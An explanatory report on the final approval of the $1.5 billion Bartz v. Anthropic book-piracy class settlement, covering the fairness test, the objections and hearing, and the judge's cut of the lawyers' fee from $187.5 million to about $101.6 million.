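Anthropic does not have to delete any AI models. Some objectors asked it to, and others wanted a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers or an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín held that these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement and the remedies available under it.

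### Anthropic's statement about its training data

News reports often describe *Bartz* as a case about training, which it originally was. The full headline of ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as "used to train the Claude chatbot", and Bloomberg Law described a lawsuit over Anthropic's "AI training process".

In the agreement, however, Anthropic states that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training data for any of its commercially released large language models. If that is true, the headline is wrong about the books in this settlement, at least for the commercial versions of Claude.

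The statement and Alsup's fair use ruling can both be true. Alsup said in the ruling that Anthropic had trained on some of its pirated books, but the statement does not cover Books3 or models that Anthropic trained for research and never released.

It is also a statement by one party to a contract, and no jury tested it. Martínez-Olguín quoted it when she rejected the requests for further remedies, but she made no finding of her own about the training data. The statement is more credible than a bare assurance because the plaintiffs had some means of checking it. The court had approved a procedure for inspecting Anthropic's training data and source code during the lawsuit.

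## The May 14 hearing and the test for final approval

Before the May 14 hearing, Alsup had granted the settlement preliminary approval, and rightsholders had claimed more than 90% of the listed books. Martínez-Olguín still had to decide for herself whether the deal was good enough to bind the whole class, including people who never responded to the notice.

### What the judge had to find

"Fair, reasonable, and adequate" is a vague standard, and until an amendment in 2018 the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* gave judges little guidance beyond those words. The federal appeals courts wrote their own lists of factors, so the test depended partly on where the plaintiffs had filed, as Veldman points out. The amendment put four questions into Rule 23(e)(2), and a judge now has to consider all of them:

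- Have the class representatives and class counsel represented the class adequately?
- Did the two sides negotiate at arm's length, as genuine opponents?
- Is the relief adequate? The judge compares it with the cost, risk and delay of a trial and appeals. She also looks at how the money will reach class members, what the lawyers will receive and when, and any side agreements.
- Does the settlement treat class members equitably relative to each other?

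The Ninth Circuit's own list comes from *Hanlon v. Chrysler Corporation*, a 1998 decision on the settlement of a nationwide class action against the carmaker. *Churchill Village v. General Electric* restated the list in 2004, and lawyers use either name for it. In a 2025 case about a data breach at California Pizza Kitchen, the Ninth Circuit said that Rule 23 now contained the key factors but that judges could still consider the others. Martínez-Olguín considered five of these:

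- the strength of the plaintiffs' case
- the risk that the class would lose its certification before the end of a trial
- how much evidence the two sides had gathered
- the experience and views of the lawyers
- the reaction of class members

The factors have no fixed weights, and a settlement can do poorly on one and still be approved. Once a trial judge has found a settlement fair, the Ninth Circuit's review is "extremely limited", according to a 2019 decision excerpted by the legal research service Alexi. Martínez-Olguín's review was therefore likely to be the most thorough the settlement would get.

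### Approving, rejecting and rewriting

A judge who dislikes one term of a settlement cannot strike it and approve the rest. The same 2019 decision repeats the Ninth Circuit's rule that courts may not "delete, modify or substitute certain provisions". Another federal court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* traces the principle to *Evans v. Jeff D.*, a 1986 Supreme Court case. The reasoning is that a settlement is a bargain, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion only for a particular release covering particular books.

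The rule can lead a court to reject a settlement that is mostly acceptable. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan once found merit in only one of the objections to a class settlement. But it rejected the whole agreement because one unfair term required people who might already have opted out to do so again.

A judge can still get terms changed by withholding approval until the parties revise them, as Alsup did in September 2025. In *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, Bishop (2026), a law professor whose work was not in the settlement, asked Martínez-Olguín to withhold approval until class members and Anthropic agreed on a new way to distribute the money.

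The lawyers' fees, expenses and service awards were the exception. The *Bartz* agreement left those amounts to the court, which helps explain why most of Martínez-Olguín's questions at the hearing were about them. Most objectors wanted more books covered or more money per book, which she had no power to order.

### The missing and sealed objections

Alsup had set the final approval hearing for April 23. By mid-January the date was off the court's calendar, and the plaintiffs had asked to restore it, according to the *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026). The date was restored, but the hearing was then moved again because of problems with the objections.

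The public could not read many of the objections because they were under seal. Bishop asked the court on April 2 to unseal her objection and the others, and class counsel did not oppose the request. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order* (2026), dated April 8, Martínez-Olguín agreed and told the clerk to unseal 43 entries on the docket, the official list of filings in a case.

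In the order, Martínez-Olguín also disclosed that the court had found more objections, which it had received earlier in the year but not yet docketed. She moved the hearing to May 14 to allow time to process them. She gave class counsel until April 10 to file any undocketed objections they had received, and until April 30 to submit a revised proposed ruling that covered the additional objections.

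She made three smaller decisions in the same order:

- Any class member who had objected on time could speak at the hearing by Zoom.
- Bishop could not have the 15 minutes she had requested, because she was not a class member.
- Anthropic could ask the court to treat certain other lawsuits as related to *Bartz*, but she was unlikely to agree.

Authors Alliance noted in a correction to its *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that at least six of the 43 filings, including Bishop's, still appeared to be sealed on April 20.

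The number of objections and comments rose from 41 in class counsel's first draft ruling to 52 in their April 30 version and 54 in the final order. If the hearing had taken place on April 23, part of the opposition would have been missing from the record, which would have given objectors an obvious ground for appeal. The three-week postponement probably made the eventual approval less vulnerable to appeal.

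### The course of the hearing

Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey told the judge that rightsholders had claimed 92.77 percent of the listed books, or about 448,000, and that he expected to pay about $3,100 for each. Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* reported that nearly 93 percent of the class had filed a claim, but the figure counts books, not people. Some large publishers own rights in tens of thousands of titles. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026) noted on the morning of the hearing that the share of authors and publishers who responded is unknown and probably lower.

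Nelson said that the reasons for approval "have only gotten stronger". He argued, among other things, that many objectors were complaining about being left out, which suggested that the deal was attractive. It was attractive to those objectors, but many of the excluded books lacked a timely U.S. registration, so their owners could not have won statutory damages in a suit of their own. Their wish to be included is therefore weak evidence that about $3,000 was enough for owners who did have a claim to statutory damages.

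Seven objectors spoke for two minutes each. The issues they raised included the treatment of books registered as a group, pseudonymous books, publishers' failures to register and the size of the payment. James Bartolomei, a lawyer for four other objectors, had five minutes. He asked for 35 more days for class members to opt out, arguing that the settlement website had lacked important court documents.

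The objectors had about 19 minutes in total to speak. That is not long for people giving up legal claims, though Martínez-Olguín also had their written objections and several written replies to class counsel.

She questioned the lawyers on five main subjects:

- **Service awards.** She asked why each class representative should receive $50,000.
- **The cost reserve.** She asked why class counsel wanted money set aside in advance instead of claiming costs back afterwards.
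- **The lawyers' fee.** She asked for the three Ninth Circuit cases that best supported a fee of the size they requested.
- **Late opt-outs.** A handful of class members had tried to leave after the February deadline. Under questioning, class counsel agreed to let all of them go, but Anthropic's lawyers objected, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Holds Hearing on Approval of Anthropic Settlement*.
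- **Unanswered objections.** Some objectors had complained that class counsel's written responses avoided their arguments, and she wanted direct answers.

The disagreement over late opt-outs arose because Anthropic had much more to lose from them than class counsel did. Anthropic pays the same $1.5 billion whether or not a few more people leave the settlement, but each person who leaves can then sue it separately.

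Martínez-Olguín took the motions for approval and for fees under submission, meaning she would decide them later in writing.

### The order issued after the hearing

She issued a short order the same day. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026) reproduces its text, which set a deadline of May 21 for two filings:

- Anthropic could submit up to two pages on why the court should not honor late opt-outs.
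- The plaintiffs had to submit another revised draft ruling, "substantively addressing objections", with the changes from their April 30 version marked.

Martínez-Olguín also said in the order that she needed nothing more from objectors and would not consider further submissions from them. They therefore could not respond to whatever class counsel now wrote about their arguments.

The order did not ask for separate briefs on the fee, the service awards or the reserve, though most of her questions had been about them. She may have felt she already had enough to decide them. Her fee ruling relied largely on hours, rates and case law that were already in the court file or easy to find.

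### Was the settlement in trouble?

Some coverage made the hearing sound like a setback. Brittain reported that the judge did not grant final approval, "instead asking for more detail". In *Anthropic's historic 1.5bn deal with authors faces questions from US judge* (2026), Miller wrote for the legal news service MLex that Martínez-Olguín would need more information on costs and fees before she could approve the deal. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Judge Delays Approval of Anthropic's $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (2026) went further, saying she had "delayed final approval".

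Observers who followed the case closely were calmer. Chat GPT Is Eating the World called the hearing "almost anti-climactic". Courthouse News wrote that the settlement had "inched toward final approval" and quoted Martínez-Olguín as wanting a brief submission to "help keep this moving". The Authors Guild expected a ruling shortly after the May 21 filings.

The calmer reading fits the evidence better. No rule requires a judge to decide at the hearing, and a ruling on 54 objections and a nine-figure fee request takes time to write. Martínez-Olguín did not ask the parties to renegotiate anything or schedule a second hearing, and she gave them only a week to file. In September 2025, by contrast, Alsup refused approval at the first hearing and told the lawyers to fix the plan. Only the hearing had a scheduled date, so "delayed" wrongly implies that she missed a date for a decision.

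The reports of trouble were right about the fee and the service awards, however. The judge questioned both at the hearing and later made large cuts to them, but she left the deal with Anthropic unchanged. She ruled on July 20, 67 days after the hearing and 60 days after the filing deadline, which was later than the calmer observers had expected.

### Class counsel's draft rulings

American lawyers often give a judge a proposed order, a draft of the ruling they want signed. Class counsel submitted one with their March motion and revised it more than once.

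The April 30 version, the *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), sorted the objections into categories and rejected them all. Several objectors then filed replies. The novelist Victoria Pinder, for example, had complained that more than 40 of her books counted as one because she had registered them together. The draft answered that any author can register books individually. Pinder replied that this did not address her point, since she had lawfully registered them as a group. On May 14, Martínez-Olguín told class counsel to fill gaps like this one.

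Her July order cites a "second supplemental proposed order" from class counsel, which appears to be the draft she had requested. The proposed order reported four more late opt-outs since March 19, for a total of nine.

Much of the July ruling closely follows the April draft, including the statement that the class's response was "overwhelmingly favorable", so the winning lawyers first wrote that phrase about their own settlement. Judges commonly adopt such language, and Martínez-Olguín made it hers by signing the order, but it is weaker evidence of her independent view than the passages that differ from the draft.

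In the section on fees, the judge rejected class counsel's method as well as their figure. She also allowed two late opt-outs that the April draft would have denied.

The July order also corrects the April draft's claim that at least 99.5 percent of *potential class members* had been sent a notice that did not come back as undeliverable. The order applies that percentage to the *books* instead. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential class members, and 506,194 of them, or about 85 percent, had one that did not come back. The order also drops a claim that the notice gave "equal dignity" to filing a claim and opting out. One objector, Chinonto Chakanga, had argued that Alsup ordered equal dignity but never found that the lawyers had achieved it.

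Class counsel may have made some of these corrections in the later draft, but the objections and the request for another revision still seem to have made the ruling more accurate.

### How the July order applied the test

Martínez-Olguín found that the settlement met every part of the test. The table lists the main grounds in the final approval order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

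| Part of the test | Main grounds for her finding |
|---|---|
| Adequate representation | The representatives gave evidence and helped negotiate, and no objection challenged them. Complaints about class counsel lacked merit. |
| Arm's-length negotiation | She saw no sign of fraud or collusion. No money goes back to Anthropic, which remained free to contest the fee. |
| Adequate relief | Class members get about $3,000 a book without the risk and delay of a trial and appeals. |
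| Equitable treatment | Each claimed book receives an equal share, and there is a process for dividing it between co-owners. |
| Strength of the case | The piracy claim was strong, but success was not assured. |
| Risk to class status | Anthropic's challenge to certification was fully briefed in the Ninth Circuit. |
| Evidence gathered | Extensive discovery had informed both sides. |
| Views of counsel | Experienced lawyers considered the deal fair. |
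| Reaction of the class | Rightsholders had claimed 91.3 percent of the books, and there were 350 valid, timely opt-outs. |

Some of these grounds are much firmer than others. The evidence-gathering was substantial. According to class counsel's April draft, it included 20 depositions, 17 discovery motions and a review of more than 80,000 documents. The risk to class status was also real.

The finding on representation also partly addresses Alsup's concern that no class representative was a publisher, since no objection challenged the representatives' adequacy. Most complaints about the balance between authors and publishers were instead that the plan favored publishers.

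The views of counsel deserve little weight. Class counsel negotiated the deal and would be paid only if the court approved it, so they were unlikely to call it unfair.

The class's reaction is better evidence, but it also has limits. Martínez-Olguín took the claims rate from the administrator's sworn April declaration instead of using the higher figure Nelson gave at the hearing. She also cited three letters of support, but her order lists two of the three writers, Bond and Miles, among those who objected to the lawyers' fee.

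Martínez-Olguín gave the least reasoning on equitable treatment. She approved the plan for dividing the money and stated in her conclusion that it treated class members equitably, but did not analyze that question separately. Pinder's objection bears directly on that question, since an author who registered 40 books one by one could receive 40 shares. She grouped the objection with requests to add books to the Works List and overruled it on that basis.

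### Objections with procedural faults

Class counsel argued that many objections were procedurally improper, and Martínez-Olguín could have rejected them on that ground without considering their substance. She refused to do so for any objection docketed by May 14. She explained in a footnote that the court had been slow to docket some objections and that class counsel had known of others but chose not to put them on the record. Holding lay objectors to strict filing rules would have been hard to justify in those circumstances.

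As a result, the written order addresses the objections more fully than the hearing did, as Authors Alliance observed. It groups them by subject and usually gives at least a brief reason for rejecting each kind.

The concession did not help people outside the class or those who objected late. Martínez-Olguín struck the objections from outside the class for lack of standing. The entertainment lawyer Donald Passman filed a conditional objection on June 30, more than four months after the deadline, and she overruled it as untimely.

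## How the lawyers' fee was calculated and cut

Martínez-Olguín cut the fee from $187.5 million to $101.6 million mainly because she based it on the lawyers' hours instead of on the size of the settlement.

### Two ways to calculate a fee

A judge in the Ninth Circuit can choose between two methods, as long as the result is reasonable. Under the percentage method, the lawyers receive a share of what they recovered:

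Fee = percentage × settlement fund

Under the lodestar method, the judge starts with the work. She multiplies the hours the lawyers reasonably worked by reasonable hourly rates. The product is the lodestar, roughly what they would have billed a client who paid by the hour. She then adjusts it with a multiplier:

Fee = hours × hourly rates × multiplier

A multiplier above 1 compensates lawyers for the risk of working for nothing. It can also reflect the quality of their work, the difficulty of the case and, most importantly, the benefit to the class.

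A judge can check the result of one method against the other. Dividing a percentage fee by the lodestar gives the implied multiplier. The Ninth Circuit encourages this "cross-check" but does not require it. In the Northern District of California, lawyers must report their hours and rates even if they ask for a percentage.

A percentage fee gives lawyers a reason to recover more and no reason to waste time, but their pay can be far out of proportion to their work. The lodestar method keeps pay closer to the work, but they earn more from a longer case, and winning another $100 million for the class raises their fee only if the judge chooses a higher multiplier.

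Class counsel hired William Rubenstein, a Harvard law professor who writes the leading treatise on class actions, as an expert witness on the fee. In the *Declaration of Professor William B. Rubenstein* (2025), he warned that the cross-check, like the lodestar method, can encourage lawyers to prolong a case. If judges cut fees because the multiplier is high, lawyers who get an excellent offer early will keep litigating until they have worked enough hours to justify the fee. He still called the cross-check the most valuable tool for detecting a windfall, and he usually argues for using it.

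### The 25 percent benchmark

The Ninth Circuit's usual starting point is 25 percent of the fund, and a judge who departs from it has to explain why. The benchmark works badly for very large settlements. Suppose two firms each do $10 million of work at their normal rates. One wins $100 million for 30,000 people, and the other wins $1.5 billion for 450,000 people with the same kind of claim. At 25 percent, the first firm receives $25 million, or 2.5 times its lodestar. The second receives $375 million, or 37.5 times, though the only difference may be that the defendant it sued harmed more people.

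Three Ninth Circuit decisions deal with this problem:

- *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (2002) requires a judge to justify any percentage, including the benchmark, by all the circumstances of the case. It also warns that the benchmark may be "of little assistance" for very large funds.
- *In re Bluetooth Headset* (2011) tells judges what to do if 25 percent of such a fund would give the lawyers windfall profits for the hours they spent. They should lower the percentage or use the lodestar method.
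- *In re Optical Disk Drive* (2020) repeats the warning from *Vizcaino*, but it does not require the percentage to fall on a fixed scale as the fund grows.

Lawyers generally call a fund above $100 million a "megafund". Anthropic's was fifteen times that amount, so class counsel could not rely on the benchmark alone, but the case law did not rule out a large percentage.

### From 25 percent to 12.5 percent

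The agreement's 25 percent cap came to $375 million, and the long version of the notice gave class members 25 percent as the maximum.

On December 4, 2025, class counsel asked for 20 percent of the settlement, according to the Daily Journal's *Class counsel request 20% fee in historic $1.5B Anthropic deal* (2025). Of this $300 million, $225 million was for class counsel and $75 million was for three firms the court had never appointed. Class counsel also promised to take their fee only on money that Anthropic had already paid into the fund, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsel file motion for attorneys fees*. This was weaker than their September promise to Alsup to be paid in step with class members.

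Anthropic opposed the motion, though a lower fee would not save it any money. It took no position on the exact fee for class counsel but suggested that the lodestar method would be a better way to calculate it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic objects to attorneys' fees for Non-Class Counsel* (2025). In *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys' Fees* (2026), class counsel Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser argued that Anthropic wanted to discourage good firms from suing it again, since the narrow release leaves it open to further class actions. That motive is plausible, but it doesn't affect whether Anthropic was right about the method.

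Alsup's criticism probably mattered more. His last major document in the case was the *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), dated December 23. In it, he calculated that class counsel's own $225 million came to about eight times their lodestar. Even on the most generous view of their work, he wrote, that sum "would bust all belief in a gigafund action". Adapting a passage from *Bluetooth*, he explained that the recovery in such a case depends overwhelmingly on the size of the class and hardly at all on the lawyers' efforts.

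On March 19, 2026, class counsel lowered their request to 12.5 percent "to allay concerns" and asked for nothing for the other firms.

The table compares the cap, the requests and the award. The last column shows each amount divided by 449,731, the number of books that owners had claimed by the final count.

| Stage | Amount | Share of fund | Multiplier | Cost per claimed book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
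| Cap in the agreement | $375 million | 25% | 13.85 | $834 |
| December 2025, all firms | $300 million | 20% | 9.32 | $667 |
| December 2025, class counsel's part | $225 million | 15% | 8.31 | $500 |
| March 2026, class counsel | $187.5 million | 12.5% | 6.92 | $417 |
| July 2026, award | $101.6 million | 6.8% | 3.75 | $226 |

Class counsel calculated the 9.32 multiplier from a lodestar of about $32.2 million, which included the other lawyers' time and work still to come. Based only on the hours worked by December, the multiplier for the $300 million was 13.45.

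### The judge's calculation

Martínez-Olguín explained the award in the final approval order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She began with the multiplier that the March request implied:

$187,500,000 ÷ $27,082,963 = 6.92

She found this "far outside the range" that judges in the circuit had accepted for very large funds. She concluded that a percentage fee would be a windfall and turned to the lodestar method.

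She accepted class counsel's lodestar without reducing it. It covered 34,381.6 hours at rates from $550 to $2,250, an average of about $788 an hour. She found that the rates matched those of comparable lawyers in the district. After considering the result, the risk, the novelty of the case and the quality of the work, she set the multiplier at 3.75:

$27,082,963 × 3.75 = $101,561,111

The fee is about 6.8 percent of the $1.5 billion. She checked that percentage against a list in *Vizcaino* of fees ranging from 2.8 to 40 percent of the fund. The check is not very demanding, because class counsel's 12.5 percent and the original 20 percent would also have passed.

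The cut from the March request was $85.9 million. That comes to about $191 for each claimed book, or $178 if spread over every listed book. An author who splits the payment evenly with a publisher gets about $96 of the $191.

Authors Alliance called the award restrained compared with the original $300 million, but "still a very large fee by any ordinary measure". The award comes to about $2,950 per hour, compared with about $5,450 under the March request.

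In her order, Martínez-Olguín explained why 6.92 was too high much better than why 3.75 was right. She noted that multipliers in the Ninth Circuit generally range from 1 to 4, which puts 3.75 near the top, but she did not say why she chose it over 3 or 4. Each quarter point in the multiplier is worth about $6.8 million, or $15 per claimed book. Some arbitrariness is hard to avoid, because there is no formula for converting "excellent result, high risk" into a number.

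### Class counsel's arguments and her answers

At the May hearing, class counsel defended their fee request by calling the settlement "the creation of class counsel" (Varona, 2026, *Authors' Attys Call Anthropic's $1.5B IP Deal Their 'Creation'*). In writing, they had based the request on the result and five other points. Martínez-Olguín largely agreed about the result, citing the settlement's record size, the payment of about $3,000 per book and the destruction of the pirated files.

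#### Risk

By mid-March, class counsel had worked more than 27,600 hours on contingency and were advancing notice and administration costs that could reach $15 million. Rubenstein added that no government investigation had done part of the work for them and that two firms carried nearly all the risk. Anthropic had reported no profit the previous year, so it might have been unable to pay a very large judgment.

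Martínez-Olguín used a multiplier well above 1 partly because she agreed that the lawyers had faced a real chance of recovering nothing. But she applied it to every hour, including nearly 11,900 that the firms expected to work after December 1, 2025. The settlement already had preliminary approval by then, so the lawyers faced much less risk of going unpaid. She could easily have justified a lower multiplier for those hours.

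#### Novelty

No court had certified a class in an AI copyright case before, and class counsel had devised the strategy of treating the downloads as a separate violation from training. Martínez-Olguín accepted that the issues were new, complex and uncertain, and counted this in the lawyers' favor.

Rubenstein went further and argued that the case had given other AI lawsuits a template, and that the judge could properly take this into account. She did not mention this benefit in her fee ruling. Most of it goes to people outside the class, so it would have been an awkward reason to charge the class more. The template also includes Alsup's ruling that training on books is fair use, which other authors may not welcome.

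#### Discovery that enlarged the class

Anthropic argued that the number of books on the Works List "drove the total recovery". This is the usual reason for paying lawyers a smaller share of a very large fund. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser answered that the list was long because of their work. Their original complaint concerned only Books3. Anthropic first tried to limit discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, to its commercially released models. It produced the LibGen and PiLiMi files only after class counsel filed several motions to compel.

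Martínez-Olguín responded in a footnote that any adequate class counsel should uncover the full scope of the misconduct, and that doing so did not make a percentage fee any less of a windfall for a settlement of this size.

This answer seems too brief, because class counsel's argument is good. Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3, so without the LibGen and PiLiMi files there might have been no class settlement. But the argument supports a high fee better than one that grows in proportion to the fund. The lawyers found the datasets, but Anthropic had already decided how many books to download. Once the lawyers had the catalogs, listing 480,000 books did not take ten times as much work as listing 48,000 would have.

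#### Efficiency

Rubenstein compared *Bartz* with nine class actions that produced funds of $1 billion or more in 2025 dollars. The lawyers in each of those cases worked between 37,466 and 677,000 hours. The *Bartz* lawyers had worked 26,191 hours by December 2025, a figure that appears to include lawyers outside the two appointed firms. They recovered about $57,300 for the class per hour of work, 3.6 times the median for the other cases.

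Martínez-Olguín replied that she expected any adequate class counsel to manage their time efficiently. She also quoted a ruling in the Volkswagen diesel emissions litigation, in which the judge reasoned that a multiplier above 1 already rewards lawyers for settling quickly, even though their efficiency keeps the lodestar down.

The recovery per hour is weaker support than it looks, because it reflects how large the fund was compared with the work, which is also why she considered a percentage fee a windfall. Rubenstein's concern about incentives is harder to dismiss. At a fixed multiplier of 3.75, an additional hour at the average rate would have brought class counsel about $2,950. A judge can discourage padding by rejecting unnecessary hours or choosing a lower multiplier, but only if she notices the padding.

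#### The claims rate

In March, class counsel cited the high claims rate and the small number of opt-outs and fee objections as signs that the class approved of their work. Authors Alliance reported that they cited the claims rate again at the May hearing.

Martínez-Olguín relied on the claims rate when she approved the settlement, but not when she set the multiplier. That distinction makes sense because a high claims rate suggests that class counsel and the administrator did a good job of reaching people, but it does not make the fund larger. People can also claim $3,000 without approving of the lawyers' fee.

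### The comparison cases

Class counsel cited several large fee awards in their March brief, and Martínez-Olguín later asked them for their three best Ninth Circuit cases. Many of the awards in the brief looked less helpful once she compared multipliers instead of percentages.

The table uses figures from the brief and the final order. The last column applies each multiplier to the *Bartz* lodestar.

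| Case | Fund | Fee as share of fund | Multiplier | Equivalent fee in *Bartz* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Facebook* user privacy (2023) | $725 million | 25% | 1.99 | $54 million |
| *High-Tech Employee* (2015) | $415 million | 9.8% | 2.5 | $68 million |
| *College Athlete NIL* (2025) | $1.976 billion | 20% | 3.3 or 3.4 | $89–92 million |
| *Bartz* (2026) | $1.5 billion | 6.8% | 3.75 | $102 million |
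| *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo* (2015) | $203 million | — | 5.5 | $149 million |
| *First Databank* (2009) | $350 million | 20% | 8.3 | $225 million |
| *Stop & Shop* (2005) | $100 million | 20% | 15.6 | $422 million |

Class counsel cited *Facebook* because the lawyers in that case had received 25 percent of the fund, twice the share class counsel were asking for. Martínez-Olguín also cited the case, but because that 25 percent was only 1.99 times the lawyers' lodestar. The *Facebook* lawyers had done several times as much work for a fund half the size, which she put at $750 million in her order.

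*College Athlete NIL*, the closest match in size, concerned payments to college athletes for the use of their names, images and likenesses. Class counsel called it "perhaps most analogous". Judge Claudia Wilken awarded $395.2 million in fees in that case and chose not to do a cross-check. But class counsel told Martínez-Olguín at the hearing that the multiplier there had been 3.3 or 3.4, about half the one they wanted from her. She noted in her order that the earlier multiplier was in line with her own.

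In *High-Tech Employee*, technology workers sued over their employers' hiring practices. The judge rejected a fee request that implied a multiplier of 4.8 as "simply too high for a settlement of this size". Class counsel in the Anthropic case pointed out that the earlier case had followed a Justice Department investigation, so the lawyers there had taken less risk. This is a fair distinction and justifies a multiplier above 2.5, but not one close to 6.92.

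*Gutierrez* was class counsel's strongest precedent from the same district. Alsup himself had awarded the 5.5 multiplier in that case, and Lieff Cabraser was among the lawyers who received it. Martínez-Olguín distinguished the case because its lawyers had gone to trial and defended the class in two appeals.

The two highest multipliers in the table come from Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, and both funds were much smaller. Rubenstein had also listed 94 cases with multipliers of 4 or more, some as high as 19, but he said the list was not representative. In the studies he reviewed, the average was about 2 for all class actions and 3.2 for those with larger funds. He thought these averages might be too low, since courts do the cross-check in only about half of cases and lawyers are more likely to propose one when it makes them look good.

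Some of the cases Anthropic cited were not close matches either. It relied partly on *In re Zoom Securities Litigation*, a 2025 decision rejecting a fee of 18.75 percent. The lawyers in *Zoom* had worked only about 3,500 hours and taken no depositions, so class counsel could reasonably say they had done far more to earn their fee.

The comparison supports a multiplier between 2 and 5.5 for a case like this one. A multiplier of 3.75 is well within that range, and 6.92 is higher than any in the table from within the Ninth Circuit.

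### Projected hours and the holdback

About a third of the hours in the lodestar were estimates of future work. The two firms had worked 22,490.6 hours by December 1, 2025, and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027, mostly answering class members' questions, checking claims and helping to resolve disputes. Counting future work is not unusual when a settlement takes months to pay out, and class counsel noted that the judge in *Facebook* had done the same. The drawback is that the class pays 3.75 times the normal rate for work that may never happen.

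Based on early figures, the forecast did not appear inflated. Class counsel reported working 5,138.5 additional hours between December 1 and March 15, or 43 percent of the projected hours in less than a quarter of the time. At the May hearing, they put their lodestar to date at about $22 million, which left about $5 million still to come.

Martínez-Olguín accepted the forecast but added a safeguard. Class counsel had already offered to wait for 10 percent of their fee, about $10.2 million, until they filed the post-distribution accounting, which is due 21 days after the settlement money has been substantially distributed. She ordered them to state in that accounting whether their actual lodestar fell short of $27,082,963. If it did, she can withhold some or all of the 10 percent. They must use their 2025 rates for this comparison, so that higher rates cannot make up for a shortfall in hours.

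At a multiplier of 3.75, the holdback covers a lodestar shortfall of up to $2.7 million. If class counsel had stopped work on the day of the hearing, which was unlikely given how much work remained, the overpayment would have been about $19 million, nearly twice the amount held back. A more realistic concern is that the holdback gives class counsel a reason to reach their forecast hours whether or not the work is needed. The order does not provide for a higher fee if they work more than they predicted.

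### The objections to the fee

Eight people objected to the fee. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser argued that this was a very small number for a class that included universities, large publishers and bestselling authors, who could afford to object if they thought the fee was too high. The argument is somewhat persuasive for the publishers, since one with 10,000 claimed titles and an even split with its authors stood to gain about $950,000 from the eventual cut. Most authors had less than $200 at stake, so their not objecting is weak evidence that they thought the fee was fair.

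The objectors made several different arguments:

- Sappington wanted to reduce the fee by 98.8 percent, because the payment per book was 98.8 percent below a maximum penalty of $250,000. The statutory maximum is actually $150,000. Class counsel replied that the comparison ignored the risk of losing.
- Sappington and Sills both assumed that class counsel were asking for the full 25 percent.
- Story argued that the fee was "disconnected from actual workload requirements" and that the hourly pay it implied was too high. Class counsel replied that a percentage fee aligns lawyers' interests with those of the class.
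- Heidi Bond, a former Supreme Court clerk who supported the settlement, was concerned about when the lawyers would be paid and whether Anthropic's finances would hold up.

Martínez-Olguín overruled all the fee objections, partly because she had already reduced the award. She also wrote that the objectors did not properly account for the risk class counsel had taken. In her view, the objectors mainly complained that the lawyers could have won more money, but did not show why the settlement was too small given the chance of losing everything.

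That description fits Sappington's objection much better than Story's. Story objected to the lawyers' pay relative to their work, and Martínez-Olguín made the same comparison when she rejected the 12.5 percent fee. She formally overruled Story's objection, but by using the lodestar method she granted much of what Story had asked for.

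## Fee claims by law firms the court had not appointed

Class counsel requested $300 million in December 2025, a quarter of it for three law firms the court had never appointed. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak worked with publishers, and the copyright firm Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard worked with authors. Their $75 million would have cost the class about $167 per claimed book. Alsup opposed paying them anything, Martínez-Olguín refused to award them fees, and all three firms have appealed.

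### Why the court decides who gets paid

Unlike people who hire their own lawyer, class members can't compare firms, negotiate a price or dismiss class counsel if they are unhappy, so the judge does some of this for them. Under Rule 23, the judge appoints class counsel after considering their experience, their resources and the work they have already done on the case, and later sets their fee.

A firm that works without an appointment avoids most of these checks. In his December 2025 memorandum for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup wrote that he had never vetted the three firms for conflicts of interest. He also had no chance to stop them from duplicating other lawyers' work or to judge whether they added anything class counsel could not provide.

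He also saw a problem of fairness between class members. A publisher that wants its own lawyer normally pays for one. If the fund pays instead, authors and other publishers bear part of the cost.

### How the firms joined the case

By Alsup's account, class counsel tried repeatedly to bring in other firms:

- In their motion for class certification, they listed Cowan DeBaets in a footnote and a signature block as "Additional Counsel for the Class". Alsup appointed only Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser.
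- After certification and just before the settlement, they filed a notice that Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak were joining them as "Publishers' Coordination Counsel". The fee request later treated this notice as the two firms' mandate to serve the class. Alsup's response was that a law firm "cannot appoint itself class counsel by showing up".
- In the settlement papers, they added "Authors' Coordination Counsel", made up of Cowan DeBaets and a fourth firm, Fairmark Partners. The coordination firms would collect contact details for class members and comment on the claim form and claims process. The draft notice named all six firms under the heading "The Lawyers Representing You".

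Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak also signed the settlement agreement. Alsup did not notice this at the time, and in December he still did not know on whose behalf they had signed.

The publishers' lawyers became involved after Alsup expanded the class to include publishers. When he suggested that change, class counsel proposed refinements and did not indicate that they would need help representing the new members.

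Before the first settlement hearing, in September 2025, Alsup ordered lawyers from the additional firms to attend. He suspected a "settlement within a settlement", in which publishers and authors' groups would privately agree on how to split the money and then impose the split on authors, including any whose contracts entitled them to all of it. He told Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey that there would be "not one penny paid to any lawyer except class counsel".

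Nelson asked for a chance to raise the question again later. Alsup answered that the fund would "probably never" pay the additional lawyers, but that he could not rule it out. In the meantime, they were working at their own risk.

Alsup then asked in writing whether anyone was paying, or expected to pay, any lawyer for work on the case. Class counsel said no, except for whatever the court might award on a fee petition, and said the same of the coordination firms. They removed those firms from the next draft of the notice.

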